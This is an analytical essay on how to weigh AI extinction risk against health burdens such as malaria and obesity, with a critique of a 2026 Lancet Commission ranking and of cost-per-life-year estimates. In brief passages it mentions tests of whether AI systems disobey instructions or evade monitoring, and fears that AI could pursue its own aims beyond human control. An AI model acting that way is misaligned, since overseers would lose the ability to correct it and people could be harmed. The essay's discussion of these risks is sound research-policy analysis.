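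*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because the ideas are persuasive, or because people who find them unpersuasive stop reading about them, in which case their lack of concern would explain their lack of familiarity.

### Whether anyone can test such a number

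Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that nobody can test these probabilities. This is very nearly true of forecasts about 2100. Suppose one person puts the probability of extinction by then at 0.4% and another puts it at 3%. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it survives, we will still learn almost nothing about who was right, because the first person gave survival a probability of 99.6% and the second gave it 97%, a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

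Christiano's claim is easier to test. If companies race ahead for three years and no takeover happens, that will be evidence of about two to one for a forecast near zero over a 50% forecast. If governments slow the companies down, Christiano's condition won't have been met and we will learn less from the test.

A better forecaster would face the same difficulty. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. They cannot test this for human extinction because there are no past cases.

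A related complaint is that the event is too vague to have a probability. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a standard formula in which risk is the probability of a hazard multiplied by the value and vulnerability of whatever is exposed to it. For malaria, each term has a clear meaning. For AI, Benthall asks what the hazard is. If an AI system helps someone design a virus, the virus does the killing, and whether it could kill everyone is a question for biologists rather than AI researchers. It is also unclear which outcomes are "similarly bad" to extinction.

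I think part of this objection also applies to the tournament. A machine learning specialist who forecasts extinction is also forecasting biology, war and politics, and probably knows less about those than about AI.

The objection is weaker against the number itself, because the tournament defined extinction precisely and a forecaster can estimate the combined probability of many routes to it without naming them all.

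The usual reply to Khlaaf is that refusing to give a number still implies one. A health ministry's decision to spend nothing on AI makes sense only under some assumptions. If a funder wants to prevent as many expected deaths as possible and spends $276 million on nets, then by the arithmetic for the Congo nets, the funder is acting as if the same money would lower the risk of extinction by less than one in 120,000.

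This reply is sound, but it establishes only an upper limit on what the money would achieve. A ministry could think extinction 10% likely and still spend nothing because it knows of no programme that would help. It could also have reasons unrelated to probability, such as a law that restricts it to treating the sick. Publishing a number also has a drawback that the reply does not address. When a table lists 22 million DALYs for AI beside 30.2 million for violence, readers will tend to assume that researchers counted both in the same way.

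### A range in place of a point

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A wide margin of error isn't enough. The top of the range for malaria's burden is more than four times the bottom, but researchers agree on what malaria is and on what data would narrow the interval. For AI, they disagree about how extinction would happen and whether future generations count. Their probabilities run from effectively zero, the view of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, to the 99% that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives for an existential catastrophe, both cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

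Some philosophers and statisticians respond with imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single numbers. Someone who gives an imprecise probability of "between 0.4% and 3%" means that the evidence gives them no reason to prefer any number in the range to any other, including the middle one.

If the probability of extinction from AI is between 0.4% and 3%, the expected burden is between 22 million and 164 million DALYs a year. Throughout that range, AI ranks above meningitis and below ischaemic heart disease. Malaria's burden falls inside the range, so whether AI ranks above or below malaria depends on which probability is used.

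An agency that needs a single ranking will want to average the two ends of the range, 0.4% and 3%. Their ordinary average is 1.7%, which gives 93 million DALYs a year. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.1%, which gives 60 million. Forecasters use both kinds of average, and the evidence about AI doesn't favour either. The choice between them changes the estimate by 33 million DALYs a year, which is more than the whole burden of violence.

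Someone has to choose where a range of probabilities ends. It's hard to justify stopping at 3% when Hubinger says more than 10%, or at 0.4% when LeCun says effectively zero. A range from zero to 10% by 2100 implies between zero and 547 million DALYs a year, which is too wide to rank AI above or below any disease. That range may accurately describe what people know, but a ministry still has to set a budget, using either a further rule for choosing within the range or a decision method that needs no probability.

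### What health researchers would ask for

Health researchers have formal ways of rating how far to trust an estimate. WHO and many other bodies use the GRADE system to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are biased, have inconsistent results or wide margins of error, or concern different people or outcomes from the ones in question. They also lower it if researchers have probably left unwelcome results unpublished.

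The trial of nets in Tanzania starts at the top of the GRADE scale. The tournament barely qualifies for a rating, because GRADE reviewers use expert opinion to interpret evidence but don't count it as evidence. Even if they made an exception, they would rate the forecasts very low, because the forecasts differ by a factor of eight and concern something that no participant has observed.

Trials are a slightly unfair comparison because they measure what a treatment does, while the probability of extinction is about the size of a problem. The burden study is a closer comparison because it also measures the size of problems. Its researchers rely on models too, but they can check them against recorded deaths, and there are no recorded deaths from AI extinction.

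An agency can still act on evidence rated very low. Under GRADE, a panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence when patients are likely to die without it, and in early 2020 governments closed schools and borders with hardly any trials to guide them. But the rating does require the agency to say openly how weak the evidence is.

It would also help to grade the certainty of each step separately. Laboratories can test whether AI systems give useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, and whether the systems disobey instructions or evade monitoring. Biologists can study how far an engineered disease might spread. Some of these steps could reach moderate certainty within a few years. The last step, from a disaster that kills very many people to one that kills everybody, would remain a matter of judgement, and the figure of 410 billion life-years depends on it.

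## The 2026 Lancet Commission's ranking of AI beside obesity and war

At the World Health Summit in Berlin in October 2026, the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health presented a burden ranking of 17 threats to health between now and 2100. The medical journal *The Lancet* set up the commission in 2022. The ranking includes the malicious use of AI, despite the limited evidence, alongside obesity, smoking, conventional war and nuclear war. One of the commission's two chairs, Christopher Murray, directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose Global Burden of Disease study assigns no burden to human extinction from AI. The other, Natalia Kanem, used to run the UN Population Fund.

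### How AI got onto the list

The commission's original plan did not include AI. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022) announced a commission on pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance (when drugs no longer kill microbes), plus any other threats that emerged. According to Down To Earth's *Lancet Commission will look at factors that will impact population health*, several international panels were already studying COVID-19, climate and conflict, while threats that might be just as serious got less attention. The new commission was meant to fill that gap.

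The list later grew to 16 factors plus high blood pressure. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls malicious use a "wildcard". At that point the Commission planned to publish at the Munich Security Conference, where most of the audience works on defence rather than health.

Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) reports that the researchers considered hundreds of candidate threats, drawing on IHME's risk analysis for 204 countries and territories. They kept those that pose the greatest danger and that governments, funders or industry can realistically address, and arranged them in a pyramid. The top tier, for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, contains only nuclear conflict and malicious AI.

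Fifteen "major catastrophic" threats rank below them, all listed in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026). Seven are health conditions or habits: obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, heavy drinking, childhood malnutrition, poor mental health and unhealthy ageing. Four are social: income inequality, poor schooling, conventional war and the collapse of health aid. The other four are climate change, air pollution, antimicrobial resistance and naturally arising pandemics. The bottom layer of the pyramid holds the wider range of risks and diseases.

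A threat must reach 1 billion DALYs by 2100 to enter the middle layer. That is about twice the toll of COVID-19, which Kanem told the summit caused roughly 500 million. As Anderson quotes the speech, Kanem applied the threshold to the total loss in the Commission's central forecast, but Dockrill applies it to avoidable loss. A disease that causes enough loss but that nobody knows how to prevent would therefore qualify only under Kanem's version.

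### The gap between two futures

The Commission measures each threat by its amenable burden, which is the difference in DALYs between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one, modelled over the years 2025 to 2100. For climate change, the best future has about 1.8°C of warming and the worst has 4.4°C, and the amenable burden is 1.89 billion DALYs.

The Commission's central forecast for all disease and injury over the period is 246 billion DALYs, or about 3.3 billion a year, somewhat more than the 2.80 billion lost worldwide in 2023. The table gives the reported figures for six threats, with yearly averages over 75 years.

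| Threat | Amenable burden, 2025–2100 (billions of DALYs) | Average per year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 | 308 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 215 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 184 |
| **Malicious use of AI** | **10.4** | **139** |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 125 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | 25 |

Malicious AI ranks fourth at best by amenable burden, behind obesity, education and inequality, which have the largest figures among the 15 threats in the middle of the pyramid. Its burden is less than half that of obesity. AI is at the top of the pyramid only because the Commission sorts threats by whether they could cause extinction before considering their size.

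Amenable burden can also be larger than what the world could still gain. A hypothetical threat might cause 10 billion DALYs in the worst future, 4 billion in the best, and 6 billion under current policies. Its amenable burden is the difference between the worst and best futures, 6 billion, but better policy would prevent only 2 billion more, because the world is already on course to avoid the other 4 billion. For climate change, any policies that have already ruled out 4.4°C of warming have already avoided part of the 1.89 billion DALYs.

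The figures can't be added together, because the researchers calculated each one separately and some of them overlap. The climate estimate includes deaths from air pollution, which is also a separate threat on the list. Obesity raises blood pressure, so if someone with both conditions dies of a stroke, the death could count toward both totals. Better schooling reduces almost everything else on the list, although part of its large figure comes from slower population growth, which leaves fewer people to fall ill.

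The researchers also seem to have used different standards of evidence for different threats. The climate figure covers only direct harms measurable today, mainly from heat and dirty air. It leaves out drought, displacement and damage to mental health, and Europa Press notes that the true burden is probably higher. The figure for malicious AI depends on a disaster that nobody has observed. Counting only harms measurable today would bring the AI figure close to zero, while counting possible disasters would add some probability of famine and war to the climate figure. The table is therefore weak evidence that AI is five times as large a threat to health as climate change.

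### Whether the AI figure includes a probability

Extinction would take about 410 billion life-years from the people now alive, more than the total burden of disease and injury that the Commission expects this century. The estimate of 10.4 billion for malicious AI is about 2.5% of the loss from extinction. Either the researchers multiplied the loss by a probability, or they assumed a disaster that is certain to happen and kills about one person in forty.

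Nearly all the evidence suggests that the Commission weighted its figures by probability. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the measure as "cumulative expected amenable" DALYs, and "expected" normally means weighted by probability. Europa Press also reports that the figures for AI and nuclear war account for both impact and likelihood.

The nuclear estimate also makes sense only on this reading. Action to prevent nuclear conflict could avert about 133 million deaths by 2100, which is less than 2% of the world's population. But the Commission treats nuclear war as a possible cause of extinction, and in one published model a war between the United States and Russia kills more than 5 billion people. The 133 million must be an average over many possible futures, most of which include no such war.

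The press accounts don't give the probability behind the Commission's figure of 10.4 billion DALYs, but Anderson reports that the Commission cites the superforecasters' 0.4% and the AI specialists' 3%. Those probabilities imply 1.6 billion and 12.3 billion DALYs, so the Commission's figure is much closer to the specialists'.

One guess is that the researchers took 3% as the worst plausible future and 0.4% as the best, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. If eight billion people each have 50 years left, they have 400 billion life-years to lose in total. 2.6% of that is 10.4 billion, which is very close to the published figure.

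This could easily be a coincidence, since other combinations of probability and loss give the same answer. The nuclear figures show how uncertain the loss is. Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives 70 healthy years lost per death, well above the 50 or so that an average person has left. The extra years may come from illness among survivors, or from a famine that kills mostly young children. If extinction from AI also meant the loss of 70 healthy years per person, the total would be about 575 billion, and the implied probability would fall to 1.8%.

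But if the guess is right, the AI figure has a serious problem, because the gap between 0.4% and 3% is a disagreement between two groups about the same future. Superforecasters did not assume that governments would regulate AI well, nor did specialists assume that they would fail to, so the gap does not measure how much policy could reduce the risk. Calculated this way, the amenable burden of AI would also drop to zero if superforecasters became more worried and raised their estimate to 3%.

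If the Commission used another method, someone still had to decide how much of the risk good policy could remove. For obesity, researchers can compare countries where average weight has risen at different rates, and look at trials of drugs and diets. There is no similar record for human extinction caused by AI. Assuming zero risk in the best future would mean assuming that policy can remove the danger completely, which few people who work on AI risk believe.

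The ranking depends heavily on this choice. Each percentage point of risk that policy could remove is worth 4.1 billion DALYs. AI would overtake obesity if the removable risk were about 5.6 points, and would miss the 1 billion threshold if it were less than about a quarter of a point. If policy could remove all of the risk, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade would give at least 41 billion DALYs, and the superforecasters' 0.4% would give 1.6 billion, slightly less than climate change. People who follow the subject closely hold both views, so AI could be first on the list or near the bottom.

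### What falls outside the list

The Commission left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely before 2100, although they could in theory cause extinction. Estimates of natural extinction risk support this decision. From the survival of Homo sapiens alone, researchers put the risk at probably less than 1 in 87,000 a year, which gives up to about 350 million expected DALYs over 75 years. That is roughly a third of the threshold for a major catastrophic threat. The longer survival record of the whole human genus gives an upper limit about ten times lower.

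Mirror life refers to organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Dockrill reports that the Commission left mirror life out because nobody has made such an organism and it is too early to quantify the danger.

Nobody has used AI to make a pathogen that could kill everyone, either. One difference is that forecasters had estimated the probability of human extinction from AI in 2022, and the Commission could use their estimate. A ranking that includes speculative threats once someone has estimated their probability will tend to favour threats that forecasters have already studied, whether or not the evidence for them is any better.

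There are better reasons to treat the two differently. AI systems exist, hundreds of millions of people use them, and their makers can see some of what people try to do with them. An article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), describes five cases from a September 2026 Anthropic report in which people used its model Claude in ways that might support biological weapons work. One user wanted help with a grant application to study which mutations make the chikungunya virus spread more efficiently and escape immunity. Another was planning experiments to adapt a dangerous bird flu to mammals.

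Legitimate virologists also study these questions, so the people in these cases may not have intended an attack. The cases still show that misuse leaves traces researchers can follow, which is not yet possible for mirror life.

A more important omission for AI is loss of control. The Commission's entry covers malicious use, "including using AI to create new bioweapons", as quoted by Dockrill. But many of the researchers most worried about extinction worry mainly about AI systems that pursue their own aims without any malicious user.

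The probabilities that the Commission cites add to the confusion, because the 2022 tournament asked about extinction from AI in general, not only from misuse. If the Commission applied those forecasts to malicious use without adjusting them, the 10.4 billion wrongly counts loss of control as misuse. The correct figure for misuse alone would be smaller, though nobody can tell by how much from the tournament medians.

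AI could also contribute to deaths that the list puts under other entries. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding decision-makers with information in a crisis. Those deaths would belong under nuclear conflict, so a ministry that wanted to prevent them would have to look beyond the AI entry.

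The ranking also has no obvious place for epidemics engineered without AI. Its pandemic entry covers only naturally occurring pandemics, and its AI entry requires AI to be involved. A pathogen that a state laboratory designed by older methods, or one that escaped by accident, fits neither entry. A health service would need much the same tests, wards and vaccines whatever the pathogen's origin.

### What a health minister could do with the ranking

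The Commission's list gives only the size of each problem's amenable burden, which is 23.1 billion DALYs for obesity and 10.4 billion for malicious AI. A health minister with some money left over couldn't choose obesity on that basis alone, because the minister would also need to know how much of each burden the money would remove.

If $100 million would close one part in 100,000 of the obesity gap or one part in 10,000 of the AI gap, spending it on obesity would avert 231,000 DALYs and spending it on AI would avert about a million. If the two fractions were swapped, the figures would be 2.3 million for obesity and 104,000 for AI. These fractions are invented, but any real decision needs estimates like them, and they affect the result much more than the difference between 23.1 billion and 10.4 billion DALYs does.

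Murray described the estimates as showing "how much health loss could be avoided in each area". Europa Press goes further and presents the gap as showing decision-makers where investment and innovation could make the most difference. The gap would show this only if closing the same share of every gap cost the same amount, and there is no reason to expect that. Obesity drugs and work to prevent AI misuse both have a price, but while the drugs' effect has been measured, no one has measured how the AI work affects extinction risk.

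The minister also has to ask who can close the gap. A government can tax sugary drinks and see the benefit in its own hospitals, but the risk from malicious AI depends largely on a few companies and the governments that regulate them, mostly in the United States and China. Health ministers in Malawi or Portugal can strengthen disease surveillance and support international rules, but they can't close much of the 10.4 billion gap however much they spend, even though their people would share fully in the loss.

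Global totals also hide large regional differences. Obesity and high blood pressure lead the list of avoidable threats in Europe, according to Redacción Médica's *Obesidad e hipertensión lideran la lista de amenazas "evitables" en Europa* (2026), whereas education ranks second globally. Sub-Saharan Africa would bear about 70% of the avoidable burden from a collapse in health aid, and its women and children have the most to lose from poor schooling. A minister there who followed the global ranking would give too much attention to obesity and too little to aid cuts.

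Malaria is not among the 17, though at its 2023 rate it would cause about 3.9 billion DALYs by 2100. The ranking presumably counts some of this burden under the collapse of health aid, which pays for many of the nets and drugs, and the Commission may expect malaria to decline. Still, bed nets are among the cheapest ways known to save a healthy year of life, and a minister working down the list would not find them named.

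The ranking can help health ministries with the earlier decision of whether a subject deserves any attention. Most ministries have experts on obesity and smoking, but far fewer have anyone who works on AI and biological weapons. By the Commission's figures, the expected loss from malicious AI is about 1.3 healthy years for each person now alive, not counting future generations. Even a fifth of that would justify employing a few people to find out what could be done.

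### The recommendations and the response

The Commission recommends that governments fund health systems that are ready for these threats and invest much more in breakthrough innovation, in climate and technology as well as medicine. The last of its three recommendations is a permanent monitor that, according to Dockrill, would keep the estimates up to date. The coverage describes no recommendation specific to AI, such as limits on what models may do or who may use them.

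Better-prepared health systems would help against an epidemic of a pathogen designed with AI for the same reasons they help against influenza, but they would do little about a loss of control over AI. Innovation could speed up vaccine development, although some of the same advances in biology make it easier to design a pathogen.

The monitor may be the most useful proposal for AI, because the forecasts behind the current entry are four years old and the forecasters expected slower progress than has occurred. But it would need new forecasts as well as new data. It could also publish each entry's probability separately from the loss, so that readers could calculate the burden using their own probability, whether 0.4% or 10%.

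Kanem defended the breadth of the list at the launch, calling the definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive". The list covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, so it includes obesity and schooling alongside nuclear war. The commissioners also argue that the threats interact and governments must deal with them together, while each still has "a realistic route to act" (Lay, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity*). Ibrahim Abubakar, a commissioner and professor at University College London, told the Guardian that the aim was to help policymakers understand the risks and how to reduce them (*Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100*, 2026).

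The Commission rightly emphasises that threats interact. Cuts to health aid, for example, close the clinics that would notice a new disease first, which makes an engineered epidemic more dangerous. However, the Commission calculated each threat separately, so its ranking leaves out these interactions. A minister who cut aid programmes to pay for work on AI could increase the risk from AI, and the table would not show it.

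Most of the early coverage led with extinction, as in Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) quotes a warning that the harm "would inflict an apocalypse on humanity". The phrase appears to come from an editorial in *The Lancet*, and the same sentence calls the likelihood low. Redacción Médica, unusually, led with obesity, which has the largest number.

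Some commentators also made the evidence sound stronger than it is. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, welcomed the report as the first international scientific study to project the likelihood of human extinction this century "based on current data". But the AI probabilities that the Commission cited are opinions forecasters gave in 2022, not data.

The title of the 凤凰网 article translates as "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity". This doesn't follow from AI's figure (10.4 billion) being larger than the nuclear one (9.35 billion). The nuclear figure averages over nuclear wars, many of which would leave survivors, so it can't be converted into a chance of extinction. Both figures also measure the gap between a good future and a bad one, and AI's gap could be wider simply because experts disagree more about AI.

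The early reports contain little criticism of the Commission's method. The closest is Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that nobody can test a probability of AI extinction, which she made before the Commission published, in the September argument over Hubinger's estimate. Her complaint also applies to the Commission's figure of 10.4 billion, but not in the same way to its 23.1 billion for obesity, because national health surveys will show over the coming decades which of the two obesity scenarios is more accurate.

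## What a dollar buys: estimates of cost per life-year

To estimate how much good a sum of money would do against an extinction risk, analysts use a simple fraction:

cost per life-year = cost ÷ (risk reduction × life-years at stake)

People now alive have a total of 410 billion life-years left. If spending $1 billion lowered the probability of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save an expected 4.1 million of those life-years, at a cost of about $244 per life-year.

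Many estimates give the risk reduction in relative terms. A 1% relative reduction lowers a 3% risk to 2.97%, a drop of 0.03 percentage points. Misreading that 1% as a full percentage point makes the programme look 33 times as effective as it is.

### The biosecurity estimate

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the formula to extinction from engineered diseases. They estimated that a century of better health systems in every country would cost about $250 billion. They extrapolated this from the World Bank's estimate of the cost of bringing human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards. The World Bank expected those standards to prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed only a 1% relative cut in extinction risk, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design a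 pathogen to defeat vaccines and drugs.

They put the number of life-years at stake at 10^16, a disputed figure that includes everyone who might live over the next 1.6 million years. The last column below uses 410 billion instead.

| Basis for the risk | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, with future generations | Cost per life-year, present people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $3,000 to $122,000 |
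| Pandemics from laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $760,000 to $38 million |
| Death tolls of past wars and terrorist attacks | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $440,000 to $1.2 million |

The survey was informal, and its 2% is the median answer for engineered pandemics. For the laboratory figure, Millett and Snyder-Beattie started from a detailed study of accidents in American research on dangerous pathogens and scaled it up to cover deliberate misuse and other countries. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation, a number they call "somewhat arbitrary". The last row is based on statistical patterns like the one among terrorist attacks with biological or chemical weapons, where an attack that kills ten times as many people is about three times rarer. They extended such patterns to attacks and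 wars that kill more than 5 billion people, and assumed that a tenth of these would lead to extinction.

Leaving out future generations raises every estimate of cost per life-year about 24,000-fold. It also makes stopping ordinary pandemics the main reason to buy better health systems, with any effect on extinction a bonus. The paper's table of results jumps from disasters that kill up to 100,000 people to extinction, so it omits pandemics like that of 1918. Fan and colleagues' curve for influenza gave 720,000 expected deaths a year. If better health systems prevented a fifth of those, they would avert about 14 million deaths over a century, at roughly $17,000 a death or $600 a life-year.

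### AI work beside bed nets

*Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does the same sum for AI and counts only present people. It supposes that $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in all, would buy a 1% relative cut in the risk. With 8 billion people and a 10% risk:

$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.10 × 0.01) = $375 per life saved

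The next table repeats the calculation with the tournament's two medians and adds GiveWell's estimate for bed nets in Congo. The cost per life-year for the nets assumes that each death averted is a young child's and saves about 80 years of life.

| Programme | Extinction risk | Cost per life saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI work, Toby Ord's estimate | 10% | $375 | $7 |
| AI work, AI specialists | 3% | $1,250 | $24 |
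| AI work, superforecasters | 0.4% | $9,375 | $183 |
| Nets in Congo | – | $4,100 | about $50 |

AI work saves lives at less than a third of the cost of nets if the specialists are right, but at more than twice the cost if the superforecasters are right. The two programmes cost the same per life saved at a risk of about 0.9%, close to the 1% that superforecasters gave when asked to assume that very capable AI arrives by 2070. In this comparison, the choice between AI and malaria therefore depends on a disagreement that four months of organised argument did not settle.

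The AI rows understate the cost per life-year for two reasons. Ord's 10% includes outcomes other than extinction, so $375 would be too low even if his estimate were right. And if the risk is spread out to 2100, many of today's 8 billion people will die of other causes before a catastrophe happens.

The figure for nets is uncertain too. GiveWell rates the grant at 16 times its benchmark, and the middle half of its plausible range runs from 5.4 to 20.8 times. If those differences came entirely from the number of deaths averted, the cost would range from about $3,200 to $12,000 per death averted. At the high end of that range, nets would be less cost-effective than AI work, even using the superforecasters' probability.

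### Where the 1% comes from

So far only the risk has varied, but the assumed effect of the money is much less well supported. The forum post's $3 billion figure comes from an old 80,000 Hours estimate that another $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. The post's author wasn't sure whether this meant a relative cut or a whole percentage point, chose the relative cut as more reasonable, and guessed the 30 years of spending that bring the total to $3 billion.

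The post's author handles biosecurity just as loosely. With Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumptions give about $104,000 per life saved. Because they call their assumptions conservative, the author thinks the figure could be ten to a hundred times lower and enters $1,000 in the table as a best guess. The table also lists general work against extinction at $125 to $1,250 per life. One reader objected that those numbers come from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show whether any programme is available at that price.

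*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum post, applies Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1% figure to extinction from any cause. It assumes that spending $1 billion a year would cut the risk per century from 1% to 0.99%, and calculates that each year's spending would save an expected 330,000 life-years, at about $3,000 each. The post's headline figure is $9,200 per life-year because it averages the cost over many simulated cases, and the cases in which the money achieves little raise the average.

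A commenter on the post describes an earlier model they helped build, in which 10,000 researchers working for ten years would lower the risk by one percentage point. They say the figure was "just pulled from the air". Another commenter assumes, without giving a source, that $1 billion of AI safety research would reduce the risk by 1% in relative terms.

Economists have had to guess as well. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models the risk that remains after spending:

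remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^G

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and G is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's central case sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at a half, so spending a full year of US GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The first 1% relative cut in risk would cost about 3% of GDP, or $900 billion, which is 300 times the cost given in the forum post.

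The next table holds the risk at 3% and changes only the assumed price of a 1% relative cut.

| Estimate | Price of a 1% relative cut | Cost per life saved at a 3% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forum comment on AI research | $1 billion | $417 |
| *Prioritizing x risks* | $3 billion | $1,250 |
| *The person-affecting value* | About $100 billion over a century | $42,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | $250 billion | $104,000 |
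| Jones, central case | About $900 billion | $375,000 |

The costs differ by a factor of 900, whereas moving from Ord's probability to the superforecasters' changes the cost by a factor of 25. The table's rows cover different dangers and programmes, so some of the variation could reflect real differences in cost. But none of these prices is based on observing what spending achieved. At the three highest prices, nets are much more cost-effective even if the risk is 10%.

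Jones doesn't present the central case as a finding, and also ran 10 million simulations that let ξ take any value from 0 to 0.99 and varied the other inputs. In 33% of them, the best amount to spend was zero, because either the risk was tiny or the spending didn't work. Jones has no data that would rule those cases out. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now", but the model supports this only on average across its assumptions.

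*The Economics of p(doom)* calls the underinvestment in AI safety "colossal", citing estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and had about 400 people working on alignment in 2022. A neglected field may well have cheap opportunities left. But spending would also be low if nobody knew how to spend the money well, so these figures don't show how much a 1% cut in risk would cost.

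GiveWell had much better evidence for nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* explains that Congo's provinces hand out nets at different times. Analysts could therefore compare families living near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets. Fewer children had malaria, and fewer died, on the side with new nets. This matched a review of earlier studies, and GiveWell has hired an independent researcher to repeat the analysis.

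For AI, researchers can run experiments only on intermediate steps, such as whether a training method makes a model less willing to help design a pathogen. Companies can also report the suspicious uses they catch, as Anthropic did, but not how many they miss or whether any would have led to an attack. Researchers still have to guess how much such results change extinction risk, and they have no similar world without the spending to compare with ours.

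### Why the best-looking estimate is probably too high

Funders compare many guesses like these and pick the most attractive. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen this way tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose three programmes are all worth zero, and a funder estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so a funder who picks that programme will expect a gain and get nothing. With ten worthless programmes the highest estimate averages about 1.5, and with a hundred about 2.5.

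Cost-effectiveness estimates tend to be wrong by a multiple. If ten programmes are equally good and estimates of them are typically off by a factor of 1.5, the best-looking one will appear nearly twice as good as it is, or about 35 times as good if the estimates are typically off by a factor of ten. The curse therefore inflates the estimates for nets too, since GiveWell also chose them from a long list, but it is likely to inflate the estimates for AI far more.

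GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued for a remedy in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky noted that the beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate applies this intuition by treating each beer as if it had already received ten average reviews of 3.66. Under that rule, three perfect reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

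For charities, Karnofsky proposed combining the estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have expected before seeing it. If both have bell-shaped uncertainty, the adjusted figure is their average, with each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. A rough estimate then hardly moves the prior. With a prior of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of X whose error is also X shrinks to

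X ÷ (X² + 1)

A larger estimate counts for less if its error grows in proportion. An estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01. Karnofsky was thinking partly of people who said that charities working against extinction must be best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

To illustrate the adjustment with an invented prior, suppose charitable programmes save an average of 50 lives per $1 million, with a standard deviation of 100. At $4,100 per death averted, nets save 244 lives per $1 million. If the standard error of that estimate is 50, the adjusted figure is 205. At the specialists' 3% risk, the forum post's price implies that AI work saves 800 lives per $1 million. If the standard error of that estimate is also 800, the adjusted figure is 62. Before the adjustment, AI work saves more than three times as many lives per dollar as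 nets, but afterwards it saves less than a third as many.

But this result depends heavily on the prior. If the standard deviation of programmes' true effects is 800 lives instead of 100, the adjusted figures are 425 for AI and 243 for nets, so AI ranks higher again. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty. BeerAdvocate gives no reason for adding ten average reviews rather than one or a hundred, and its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. It does at least know the average score of all its beers, whereas nobody has a list of past attempts to prevent extinction and their results. A funder could reasonably compare AI work with health charities, scientific research or arms control, which would give very different priors.

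Choosing by informal judgement doesn't avoid the problem, because a funder who compares hunches and acts on the most exciting one is also selecting for error, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) argues about grants. Karnofsky's argument still supports only a modest rule, which is to prefer the programme with better evidence when two have the same estimated cost per life. GiveWell (2017) still gives significant weight to the strength of the evidence and the organisation's track record alongside its cost-effectiveness figures.

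### Later dollars, and dollars that do harm

The forum post's figure of $1,250 a life is an average over a whole $3 billion programme, but a donor today needs to know what the next dollar does. The cheapest and most obvious work usually comes first. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, a further dollar achieves a tenth as much once total spending has grown tenfold. A cost of $1,250 a life would then become $12,500, three times the cost of saving a life with nets.

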